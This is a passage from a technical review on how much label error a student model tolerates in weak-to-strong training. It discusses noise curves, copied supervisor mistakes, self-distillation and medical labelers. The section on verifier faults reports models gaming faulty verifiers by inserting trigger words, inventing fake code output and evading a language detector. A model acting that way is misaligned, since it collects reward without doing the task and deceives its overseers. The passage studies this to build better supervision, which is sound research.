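| 10,000 | 34% |
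| 100,000 | 45% |

A statement such as "this model tolerates 25% label error" is incomplete without the number of labels. A developer who measures the tolerance on 10,000 examples and then has the supervisor label only 2,000 will set the error threshold too high.

If several supervisors share the labeling and each example is assigned to one of them at random, their average error rate replaces η, as in the baseline method of *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019). For example, if a supervisor with 10% error and one with 30% each label half the examples, the average is 20%, and the student needs 2.8 times as many labels as it would with clean ones. With the better supervisor alone, it would need 1.6 times as many.

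If the errors were random, the developer could estimate their rate without clean labels. The correct rule disagrees with exactly the labels that were flipped, so if it is among the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate of any candidate on a large sample is close to η. Diochnos describes an algorithm that uses this fact to find a safe upper limit on the noise rate. With a real supervisor, the method can badly underestimate the error rate, because a student that learns the supervisor's mistakes also disagrees with few labels.

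### Curves for handwritten digits

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, measured how well a small neural network tolerates different rates of label error on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the network on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. Before training, they changed each label to one of the nine wrong digits with a fixed probability. They did this only once per experiment, so the network never saw the same image with different labels and could not average the errors away.

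| Training labels wrong | Network's test error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A network trained on digit images with 80% of the labels wrong still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. It could do this because the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one. When 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the images of a 7 are still labeled 7, while each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 9%. Test error rises sharply at higher levels of corruption. At 90%, the labels would contain no information because all ten digits would be equally likely.

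On this curve, how much label corruption the network tolerates depends on the standard. It tolerates 80% corruption if it may make at most 10% errors, but even 50% is too much if it may make at most twice as many errors as with clean labels. If the corrupted labels are treated as the supervisor, PGR falls only from 97% at 50% corruption to 91% at 80%, although the test error at 80% is eight times the error with clean labels.

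Guan and colleagues also calculated how many clean labels a noisy set is worth. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the true answer. A label that is right 20% of the time has about 2% of the information of a clean one, so 60,000 such labels should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. For yes-or-no questions, the same calculation gives 1.9, 3.6, 8.4 and 34 noisy labels per clean label at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These numbers are somewhat higher than the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule gives, but they rise just as steeply.

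Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how tolerance changes with the size of the dataset. They kept a set of clean labels and added a fixed number of random labels for each, rather than corrupting existing ones. They then measured how many clean labels a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST.

| Random labels per clean label | Clean labels needed | All labels | Share wrong |
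|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 82% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 510,000 | 88% |

The network could thus tolerate about 82% label error with 22,000 labels and 88% with 510,000 while still reaching 90% accuracy. The rule for random flips predicts this increase in labels quite well. If a share s of yes-or-no labels is clean and the rest are coin flips, then 1 − 2η equals s, so the total number of labels needed should grow as 1/s². Between the two rows, s falls from 1/11 to 1/51, which should require about 21 times as many labels. The experiment required 23 times as many, even though the rule is for two possible answers and MNIST has ten.

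The researchers also made some wrong digits more common than others among the labels. The network still did well as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by a small margin. Students can differ greatly in how much label error they tolerate. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a four-layer network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, reached only 40%.

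Keeping the recipe fixed leaves open whether to retune the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) at each noise level. Rolnick and colleagues tried four rates at each level and kept the best, and they found that noisier labels generally called for a lower rate. A developer who tunes the rate only on clean labels will probably measure a lower tolerance than one who retunes it for each noise level. Either choice is legitimate if the developer treats the real supervisor's labels the same way.

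### Language tasks

Tolerance also varies between tasks for the same model. Bhardwaj, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding*, trained BERT-base, an early pretrained language model, on seven tasks with 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels changed at random. They also corrupted the labels that decided when to stop training, so the results don't depend on clean labels for early stopping. Four of the tasks gave these accuracies:

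| Task | Possible answers | 0% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2 | 93.1% | 91.5% | 56.7% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2 | 91.6% | 87.9% | 64.7% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 2 | 91.6% | 72.4% | 63.6% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 85.0% | 81.8% | 76.5% |

If tolerating label error means staying within five points of the result with clean labels, BERT-base tolerates 25% error on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI but not on QQP, where it lost 19 points. An error threshold based on the first row would have been far too high for the third row, even though both rows used the same model and had almost the same accuracy with clean labels.

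When 50% of the labels are wrong, the effect depends on the number of possible answers. SST-2 has two, so flipping half the labels removes the information in them, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. On MNLI, which has three, the correct label was still about twice as common as either wrong one, and accuracy fell by only 8.5 points.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

These experiments all use definite labels, each either right or wrong. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) shows that a student can tolerate considerably more label error when it trains on probabilities instead. In self-distillation, a teacher trains on partly wrong labels, and then a student with the same architecture trains on the teacher's predictions for the same examples.

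Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features of an example and turns the sum into a probability. It assumes that:

- the two answers are equally common, and chance has flipped the same share p of each;
- each example's features form a vector of length one, with vectors at right angles if the examples have different answers and equally similar if they have the same answer;
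- the training data are unlimited and represent everything the models will meet, so a wrong label that a model has memorized counts as a test error;
- teacher and student train with the same penalty on large weights, within a certain range of strengths.

The strength of the penalty enters through a number r between 0.10 and 0.54, which is lower when the penalty is stronger. The student then gets every answer right, and the teacher gets only a share 1 − p right, whenever p lies between

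max( (1.08 − r)/2.08, (1 + r)/3.7 )  and  1 − 0.51 · (1 + r)²/(1 + 2r)

For r = 0.3, the range is 37.5% to 46.1%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the student is always right even though the teacher is right only 60% of the time.

In this range the teacher fits all the labels it trained on, including the wrong ones, but it is less sure of the wrong ones because similar examples with correct labels pull its predictions toward the truth. In an invented example, it might give the correct answer a probability of 0.85 where the label was right and 0.45 where it was wrong. Rounding these to 1 and 0 would restore the original labels, errors included, and a student trained on them would copy the teacher. As a training target, 0.45 is a much smaller error than 0. The student's own training again pulls its predictions for similar examples together, which raises the 0.45 above 0.5. This also lowers its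 confidence on the examples whose labels were right.

Below one level of corruption, the teacher makes no mistakes, so the student cannot improve on it. Above a second level, still under 50%, the student repeats the teacher's errors, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 1 − p, where p is the teacher's error rate. A developer who had measured perfect accuracy at 30% and 40% corruption would have no warning of this drop, so extending a tolerance curve beyond the highest rate tested is unsafe.

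The theorem assumes that teacher and student are equally capable and that the original errors are random, so it doesn't show how a strong student copes with a weak supervisor. It also assumes features much more orderly than those in real data. But in experiments on image datasets, Das and Sanghavi likewise found that the student gained nothing over its teacher with clean labels and gained more as corruption increased. So an evaluator who relies on a curve drawn with definite labels may reject a weak model that would be adequate if the student trained on its probabilities.

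### A decision encoder and its two labelers

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares a tolerance curve with the quality of labels from actual models. The student is Laya, a decision encoder with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability.

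The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the messages to fit answers chosen in advance. The same model then read each message without being shown the intended answer, and the researchers kept the message only if the model picked that answer. This left 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. The labels that count as clean are therefore one model's outputs, and the check can't remove mistakes the model makes both when writing a message and when reading it.

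Khan and Misri corrupted the training labels in two ways. Random noise replaced the correct answer with any of the other options. Confusable noise replaced it with the wrong option that Laya rated most likely after training on clean labels. For instance, questions about logging in were labeled as questions about passwords.

| Training labels | Laya's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% |
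| 20% random errors | 83.5% |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% |
| 20% confusable errors | 79.4% |

Suppose the student may lose at most two points. With random errors, Laya meets this standard at 10% and fails it at 20%, and linear interpolation puts the tolerance at about 16%. With confusable errors, interpolating from the clean result gives a tolerance of only about 5%. Someone using the random curve would therefore accept a supervisor with 10% confusable errors and lose almost four points. The confusable curve may slightly overstate the loss, because the researchers used the test examples to identify which options Laya confused.

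The harm from label errors again depended on the amount of data. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered performance by 3.4 points with all the training examples and by 5.6 points with half the examples. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was worth about 1,100 clean examples, or 39% of its size. The rule for yes-or-no questions gives 36%, but the match is probably partly luck, because many of Laya's questions have more than two options and the estimate comes from a single run.

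The researchers had a model from another family answer all the test questions to see how much error their labels might contain. A file name in the appendix suggests it was Gemma 4 31B. The two labelers disagreed on 37 of the 1,065 questions, or 3.5%. On the measured curves, a 3.5% error rate would cause a drop of about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable. About half of the disagreements on multiple-choice questions involved the confusable option, so the true drop may lie in between. The labels are adequate by the two-point standard.

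When two labelers disagree on a question, at least one is wrong, so a 3.5% disagreement rate means their error rates add up to at least 3.5%. The total could be much higher, because the comparison misses every question on which both make the same mistake.

Both labelers are also stronger than the student. Qwen3.8-27B has almost 70 times as many parameters as Laya. The second labeler matched Qwen's answers 96.5% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the fully trained Laya. The study therefore covers the ordinary case of a large model teaching a small one. It shows how to compare a curve with a labeler, but not whether the comparison works when the labeler is the weaker model.

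There was only one training run for each kind and level of noise. The interval around the result for 10% random errors runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the apparent lack of harm is uncertain. Random errors also lowered Laya's confidence relative to its accuracy. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 24.3 points below it with 40% random errors. A company that sends uncertain cases to a human would have many more to send. If its standard limited that number, it would have to measure the student's tolerance for label error by confidence as well as accuracy.

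### Errors in rewards

The same kind of curve exists for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a language model attempts a task, a verifier such as a set of software tests marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like those marked right more likely. A wrong mark acts much like a wrong label.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with increasingly unreliable marks. The model's results stayed within one percentage point of those it achieved with clean marks at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They caution that the true losses could be larger and that these numbers don't establish a general threshold. They conclude that the error rate alone doesn't describe how useful the marks are for training.

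*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) questions whether the noisy data in earlier work still contained correct answers. If it did, a tolerance curve based on that data would overstate how much label error the student tolerates. For example, if a researcher believes that 50% of the labels are wrong but a fifth of those are right, the true error rate is only 40%. It is therefore as necessary to check the corrupted labels as the clean ones.

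### Using the curve to choose a supervisor

No published study seems to have used a tolerance curve to select weak supervisors for a stronger model. Li and Cai come closest, but they judge each supervisor by what the student inherits from it and set no threshold for the error rate. So there is no direct evidence of how often the procedure would accept a bad supervisor or reject a good one.

The experiments suggest that the threshold for random errors is more likely to pass an inadequate supervisor than to reject an adequate one. Random errors are close to the best case, because the student can reproduce them only by memorizing individual examples. A supervisor that fails this threshold will usually fail with its real errors too, unless its probabilities contain useful information that definite answers would lose. Passing is much weaker evidence, as Laya's results with confusable errors show.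 A developer could reasonably use the curve to shorten a list of candidate supervisors, and then train the student on labels from those that remain.

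## Why supervisors with the same error rate teach different things

An error-rate threshold treats any two supervisors with the same rate as interchangeable. Suppose a company can choose between two small models to label complaints as urgent or not urgent, and each is right 80% of the time. Supervisor C makes its mistakes at random. Supervisor D is right about everything except urgent complaints in polite language, which it always labels "not urgent". For an invented batch of 1,000 complaints, their labels look like this:

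| Kind of complaint | Number | Supervisor C's labels | Supervisor D's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, angry | 300 | 240 urgent, 60 not | 300 urgent |
| Urgent, polite | 200 | 160 urgent, 40 not | 200 not urgent |
| Not urgent | 500 | 100 urgent, 400 not | 500 not urgent |

Each supervisor gets 200 complaints wrong. Suppose the student can tell the three kinds apart, has plenty of examples, and gives each kind its most common label in the training data. A student trained on C's labels then gets every complaint right, while one trained on D's labels gets all the polite urgent complaints wrong and is 80% accurate, the same as D.

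The student's final error rate is the share of examples that belong to groups where most of the labels are wrong. Suppose a third supervisor, also 80% accurate, mislabels 200 of the 360 complaints of one recognizable kind and labels everything else correctly. Most labels for that kind are wrong, so the student gets all 360 wrong and is 64% accurate. With unlimited data, a supervisor with error rate η can therefore produce a student whose error rate is anywhere from zero to almost 2η.

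Real students have limited data, and pretraining may favor the right answer even where most labels are wrong. Experiments are needed to show how much the pattern of errors matters in practice.

### Errors the student can copy exactly

Burns and colleagues set up a case in which the student could reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes. They used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers to mark as correct or incorrect.

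1. They ran a mid-sized model related to GPT-4 on the questions and recorded its internal features, a long list of numbers for each question.
2. They trained weak supervisors on 10,000 examples with clean labels. Each supervisor saw only the first k numbers in the list, and supervisors with a smaller k were weaker.
3. Each supervisor labeled the other 13,000 examples with definite answers.
4. They trained a student on those labels, using all the features.

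The supervisors and students were linear probes, classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A student could copy any supervisor exactly by using the supervisor's weights for the first k features and zero for the others.

The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on many more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had learned the supervisors' mistakes as well as the task. Agreement stayed somewhat below 100%, which the researchers attribute to the limited training data and a light penalty on large weights.

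The researchers then replaced each supervisor's labels with clean labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. The same kind of student now became substantially more accurate than its labels.

They also tested a mixture of errors by randomly flipping various shares of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, which means it learned the supervisor's own mistakes but not the random ones.

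Suppose a supervisor gets 25% of its labels wrong in a predictable way, and random flips then change 10% of all its labels. The supervisor's error rate is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. A student that behaves as in the experiment would have an error rate of about 25%. If all of the 30% had come from random flips, the student could have come close to its ceiling. A developer who measures only the supervisor's total error rate can't tell these cases apart.

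The experiment is an extreme case, because a linear probe lacks the preference for the truth that pretraining may give a language model.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues therefore ran a similar comparison with language models. For each dataset, they counted a real weak model's mistakes, then made five other sets of labels by flipping enough clean labels to match the weak model's accuracy.

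| Examples with wrong labels | How a student might recognize them |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | By whatever confuses the weak model |
| A random selection | It can't |
| Those with the longest prompts | By length |
| Those with the shortest prompts | By length |
| Those the ceiling model was least sure of | By how difficult they are for the strong model |
| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | By how obvious the answer is to the strong model |

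The researchers plotted the PGR for each dataset but did not summarize the spread in a single number. They write that generalization can "vary wildly" with the structure of the errors. How well the training term they added to encourage confident predictions worked also depended on that structure. Random noise gave good generalization, but they warn that it is very unlike the errors human supervisors would make.

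The last two sets show why it matters which examples have the wrong labels. Suppose each set mislabels 20% of the examples. If those are the examples the ceiling model is least certain about, and it gets only 60% of them right, a student that copies every wrong label loses at most 12 points compared with the ceiling (60% of 20). If the ceiling model gets all the mislabeled examples right, the student can lose 20 points.

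In another experiment, they kept the weak model's labels but added a sentence to each prompt giving the weak model's answer, such as "I think this is correct", and asked what the student thought. The student could then predict every label by reading the prompt.

| Training method | PGR with the original prompts | PGR with the weak answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
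| With the term for confident predictions | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The labels, including the mistakes, were the same in both cases. A developer could not have predicted the difference from the labels and the correct answers alone, because only the student's ability to predict the labels had changed. The developer also has to consider what the student can see in the input.

This is a particular concern when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models may never have learned features that help to imitate a small model, whereas future models will probably know a lot about how people judge things. A strong student could therefore predict a person's mistakes more easily than those of a small model with the same error rate.

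### What agreement reveals about copying

Agreement helps to measure how far a student has copied its supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, each of the student's mistakes either repeats one of the supervisor's mistakes or is new. The invented figures below describe two students of a supervisor that gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right:

| | Student that copies many mistakes | Student that copies fewer |
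|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 650 |
| Only the supervisor right (new mistakes) | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong (shared mistakes) | 200 | 120 |
| Only the student right (corrections) | 100 | 180 |
| Agreement | 85% | 77% |
| Student's accuracy | 75% | 83% |

Agreement between the student and the supervisor is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, here 70%, when the mistakes they share outnumber the student's new ones. Agreement is lower than the student's accuracy when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes, as the more accurate student does.

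Burns and colleagues found that students trained with ordinary fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates in language tasks, chess and reward modeling, at every model size. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases, most of the students' mistakes on yes-or-no tasks were ones the supervisor had also made. Adding the term for confident predictions lowered agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where the term helped most, agreement fell below the student's accuracy.

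A student that shares a mistake with its supervisor didn't necessarily learn it from the supervisor's labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got them wrong even with clean labels. The ceiling model, trained on clean labels, provides a baseline. If it gets 80 of the supervisor's 300 missed questions wrong, only about 120 of the 200 shared mistakes in the first column are due to the weak labels.

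The same caution applies to the finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Larger students make fewer mistakes anyway, so some decline would occur even without copying. The trend surprised Burns and colleagues because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggest that it occurs partly because pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited.

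Within one task, some kinds of error also pass to the student more readily than others. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) covers a task in which a model finds names in a text and sorts them into types, such as people or places. A large language model labeled the training text, and XLM-RoBERTa learned from its labels. The comparison then counted how many of the trained model's test errors fell where the language model had also made an error:

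| XLM-RoBERTa's error | Share at places where the labeler also erred |
|---|---|
| Found only part of the name, or too much text | 81% |
| Missed the name | 79% |
| Marked something that was not a name | 63% |
| Chose the wrong type | 55% |

Some of these errors could come from difficult text rather than copying. Still, the differences suggest that a labeler that often misses names will pass on more of its mistakes than one that confuses their types, even if both make the same number of errors.

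### Students correct errors before they copy them

Students often improve at first and then begin to learn their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tracked agreement for the six sets of labels and often saw this pattern with the real weak model's labels. The copying began much sooner when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout because they never learned to predict which labels were wrong.

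*Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) offers an explanation. In its main experiment, the student model, T5-base, learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences from labels produced by the language model Codex. The student fitted the more accurate labels first, and midway through training some of its answers on the training sentences were better than the labels.

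Zhao's explanation is that training adjusts the student most often for the patterns that recur most often. Once the student has learned a common pattern from mostly correct labels, it can apply that pattern to a similar sentence with a bad label. Further training then pushes it to replace its better answer with the bad label.

If so, leaving out the labels that the student is slow to fit should help, and it did. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model finds. Codex worked from 50 human-labeled examples.

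| Source of the answers | Penn Treebank | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, the teacher | 74.5 | 62.3 |
| Student trained on all of Codex's labels | 77.2 | 65.6 |
| Student trained on the labels it fitted best | 78.1 | 68.2 |

The teacher, Codex, had 175 billion parameters and the student, T5-base, had 220 million, so the experiment shows the order in which a student learns noisy labels, not how a strong student learns from a weak teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same order in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a theoretical study of a small image network learning from a simpler one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could make it worse.

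A tolerance curve based on random label flips may show no harm from long training, so a developer may choose a late stopping point. With the real supervisor's labels, the student might have started copying mistakes long before then. Measuring tolerance at several stopping points wouldn't solve the problem, because the student can't learn to predict random flips however long it trains.

### A medical labeler compared with random flips

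In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared a real model's labeling mistakes with random label flips on medical images. The model was BiomedCLIP, which matches medical images with written descriptions, and it labeled the images without any training on the tasks. For the random flips, they started with correct labels and flipped some at what they considered the same error rate. They trained students on each kind of weak label together with some clean labels.

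They measured performance by ROC AUC (AUC for short), which shows how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For tasks with several categories, they averaged the AUCs of the individual categories.

The ranges in this table cover different numbers of clean labels, from 10 to 1,000 for the first two datasets and from 50 to 1,000 for the third.

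| Dataset | Weak labels | Stated error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's labels | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM: does this tissue contain cancer? | 50,000 | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| ISIC 2019: which of eight skin conditions is this? | 5,000 | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14: which of 15 labels apply to this chest X-ray? | 5,000 | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

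With the same number of clean labels, BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower than randomly flipped labels did on PCAM and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on ISIC 2019. On the chest X-rays, they gave an AUC about 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

PCAM is the clearest comparison because it has a single yes-or-no question and equal numbers of both answers. BiomedCLIP's own AUC was about 0.84, and students trained on its labels scored barely higher, as one would expect if they copied its mistakes. Students trained only on clean labels reached 0.832 with 50 labels, 0.868 with 100, 0.936 with 1,000 and 0.970 with 5,000. So 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels trained students as well as between 50 and 100 clean ones, while the same number of labels with random flips did as well as between 1,000 and 5,000 clean ones.

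On ISIC 2019, BiomedCLIP answered only whether a skin condition was malignant or benign, and the researchers spread that answer over the eight categories. Its malignant-or-benign answers were wrong 35.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the random labels. The two figures presumably count errors over different sets of categories, so they are harder to compare than the PCAM figures.

The chest X-rays gave the opposite result because most of the findings are rare. Hernias appear in only 0.2% of the images, or about 10 in 5,000. Flipping 28.3% of the hernia labels at random would leave about 7 real hernias labeled positive, but it would also give positive labels to about 1,412 X-rays without a hernia. Even for infiltration, the most common finding at 17.7%, nearly two thirds of the positive labels would be wrong.

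In principle, a student could still learn from these labels, since an X-ray with a hernia is about 2.5 times as likely to be labeled positive as one without. With enough X-rays, the flips should average out, but 7 real cases among 1,412 false ones are far too few.

BiomedCLIP's labels contained much cruder information. The model judged only whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal, and the researchers copied that answer to all 15 labels. An abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show almost any disease, so the answer helped the student rank patients. With 100 clean labels, the AUC for edema, a buildup of fluid, was 0.799 using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 using random flips.

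The copying failed for the label "No Finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. An answer of "abnormal" should make that label negative, but copying the answer made it positive. With 50 clean labels and 50,000 weak ones, the student's AUC for "No Finding" was 0.284, much worse than guessing. This failure was not visible in the average over 15 labels, so a developer who needed to recognize healthy patients would have accepted a harmful supervisor.

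The 28.3% error rate also applies only to the normal-or-abnormal question. After the copying, every X-ray that BiomedCLIP called abnormal would have had a positive label for hernia, and almost all of those labels would have been wrong. The error rates for individual findings may therefore have been quite different from 28.3%, so this is a weak test of equal error rates. It does show that labels can contain useful information even when many are wrong.

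The students in the study had between 8 and 89 million parameters, fewer than BiomedCLIP's 400 million, so the comparison is evidence about the structure of errors, not about weak-to-strong training itself.

### Marking errors that a model can exploit

Predictable errors can do even more harm in reinforcement learning, where the model's behavior affects which errors the verifier makes. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

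Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using verifiers with deliberate faults. When the verifier marked answers correctly, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random wrong marks | Slower learning, similar final performance |
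| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final performance |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Performance stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Performance falls almost to zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because they encouraged different behavior. A model only had to put "Certainly" in front of an otherwise normal solution, but to include "python", the models learned to write something that looked like computer code and to invent its output.

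A verifier with a lower error rate could even give a worse result. One verifier accepted wrong answers close enough to the correct number, whether too high or too low. Another accepted them on only one side of the correct number, so it made fewer errors at the start. Training with the one-sided verifier still ended worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

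By contrast, one verifier rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. The models still improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. The high error rate delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the models could find a way around the errors.

These results don't carry over directly to ordinary training on weak labels, because there the student can't change the labels it receives. But they confirm that even a very low initial error rate doesn't guarantee safety if the model can learn the pattern behind the errors.

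### When a random-noise threshold is too generous or too strict

An error-rate threshold based on randomly flipped labels is too lenient when the student can recognize the kinds of examples its supervisor gets wrong and most of the labels on those examples are wrong. In that case, more weak labels and longer training tend to make the problem worse. Human labels may be riskier than a small model's labels if the student is good at predicting human judgments.

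The threshold can also be too lenient when only the wrong answer is predictable. Khan and Misri randomly chose which labels to corrupt, but their confusable errors always replaced a given answer with the same wrong one. With 12 options and a 40% error rate, random errors leave the correct label at 60% and give each wrong option less than 4%. Confusable errors give one wrong option the full 40%, so the correct label's lead shrinks from about 56 percentage points to 20.

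With enough data, the student should still learn the correct answer, but it needs more examples when the correct answer's lead is smaller. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters. With 40% errors, it lost 19.5 points when the errors were random and 35.1 when they were confusable. Khan and Misri didn't test errors that always went to the same non-confusable option, so they can't tell how much of the extra harm came from the options' similarity.

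The threshold is likely to be too strict when random flips would make false positives outnumber the true cases of a rare category but the supervisor's errors would not. It can also be too strict when labels are scarce. In the example of the 1,000 complaints, supervisor D's labels are perfect outside the polite urgent group, so a student can learn the rest of the task from relatively few labels. Supervisor C makes errors on all kinds of complaints, and its student needs about 2.8 times as many labels as it would with clean ones. D may therefore be the better supervisor when there are few labels, and C when there are many.

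A supervisor's errors on examples that the student would get wrong anyway also do less harm than the threshold implies, provided the student doesn't generalize them to easier examples. How much less depends on the highest accuracy the student could reach on those examples.

A developer with a small sample of clean labels can adapt the tolerance curve to the supervisor. If the sample shows, for example, that the supervisor mislabels 70% of polite urgent complaints and 5% of the others, the developer can corrupt the labels for each kind of complaint at those rates instead of using one rate for all. The resulting curve would still leave out any pattern the developer hadn't noticed, but it would no longer treat supervisors C and D as equally good.

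## Whether a tolerance measured on one model holds for another

A tolerance curve describes only the student model it was measured on, even if it imitates a real supervisor's pattern of errors. To save computation, a developer would prefer to measure the curve on a small student and apply the resulting threshold to a large one. This works only if both students tolerate about the same amount of error. Besides size, the two students may differ in amount of pretraining, model family (a series of models with a common design and similar training data, such as Qwen or Llama) and the method the developer uses to train them.

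### Larger students

Burns and colleagues (2023) found that, on language tasks, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They saw this without stopping training early, and the trend remained when they compared the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. If this trend held generally, a tolerance measured on a small student would at worst be too strict for a large one.

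However, a student that is capable of imitating its supervisor should still end up doing so if it has enough labels.

The finding and the objection are compatible because they concern different amounts of data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are two possible explanations for a student's training labels: they are the truth with random errors in 20% of cases, or they follow the supervisor's habits exactly. The first explanation gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.2, while the second predicts every label with certainty. Each label therefore adds an average of 0.72 bits of evidence for the second explanation, where one bit doubles the odds. If pretraining biases the student toward the first explanation by 1,000 bits, about 1,400 labels cancel that bias. With 10% errors, it takes about 2,100 labels.

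A larger student that favors the truth by 2,000 bits could use twice as many labels before it started copying the supervisor. It would still copy eventually, and might do so sooner if it could already predict the supervisor's behavior well. Real training doesn't weigh explanations this neatly, but the calculation shows why a comparison of students has to state the number of labels. A threshold measured on a small student could be too strict for a large one trained on 2,000 labels and too lenient for the same large model trained on 200,000.

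*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports results with real weak labels on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. The smallest model in each family was the supervisor and labeled the training questions. On the test questions, OLMo2-1B was right 43.1% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 52.6%.

| Student | Before training | After weak labels | After clean labels | Points lost to label errors |
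|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 0.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 |

Suppose the standard allows a loss of at most three points. A developer who tested the OLMo2 supervisor only on the smallest student would accept it, but both larger students would lose more than three points. In the Qwen3 family, a decision based on the smallest student would be correct for all the others. The OLMo2 supervisor also made more mistakes than the Qwen3 supervisor, so the students alone may not explain the difference between the families.

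OLMo2-13B already answered 73.8% of the questions correctly before training, far more than its supervisor did. Training on the weak labels added only 0.9 points, about 12% of what clean labels would have added. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 83%, which is misleading here because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's score rather than over the model's own score before training.

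### Students with different amounts of pretraining

In the theory of Yao and colleagues, a student can learn from weak labels only if pretraining has brought it near the solution. They represent the student, the supervisor and the truth as directions in a high-dimensional space. The smaller the angle between the student and the truth, the fewer errors the student makes.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in 10,000 dimensions is typically more than 89 degrees from the correct one. For the difficult kind of task in this theory, the useful signal at that starting point is too weak to distinguish from the noise of individual examples, so the student fails even with clean labels.

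Nearer to the truth, training on weak labels pulls the student the right way. If x is the student's distance from the truth, the pull toward it is at least

μ · x² − φ · x

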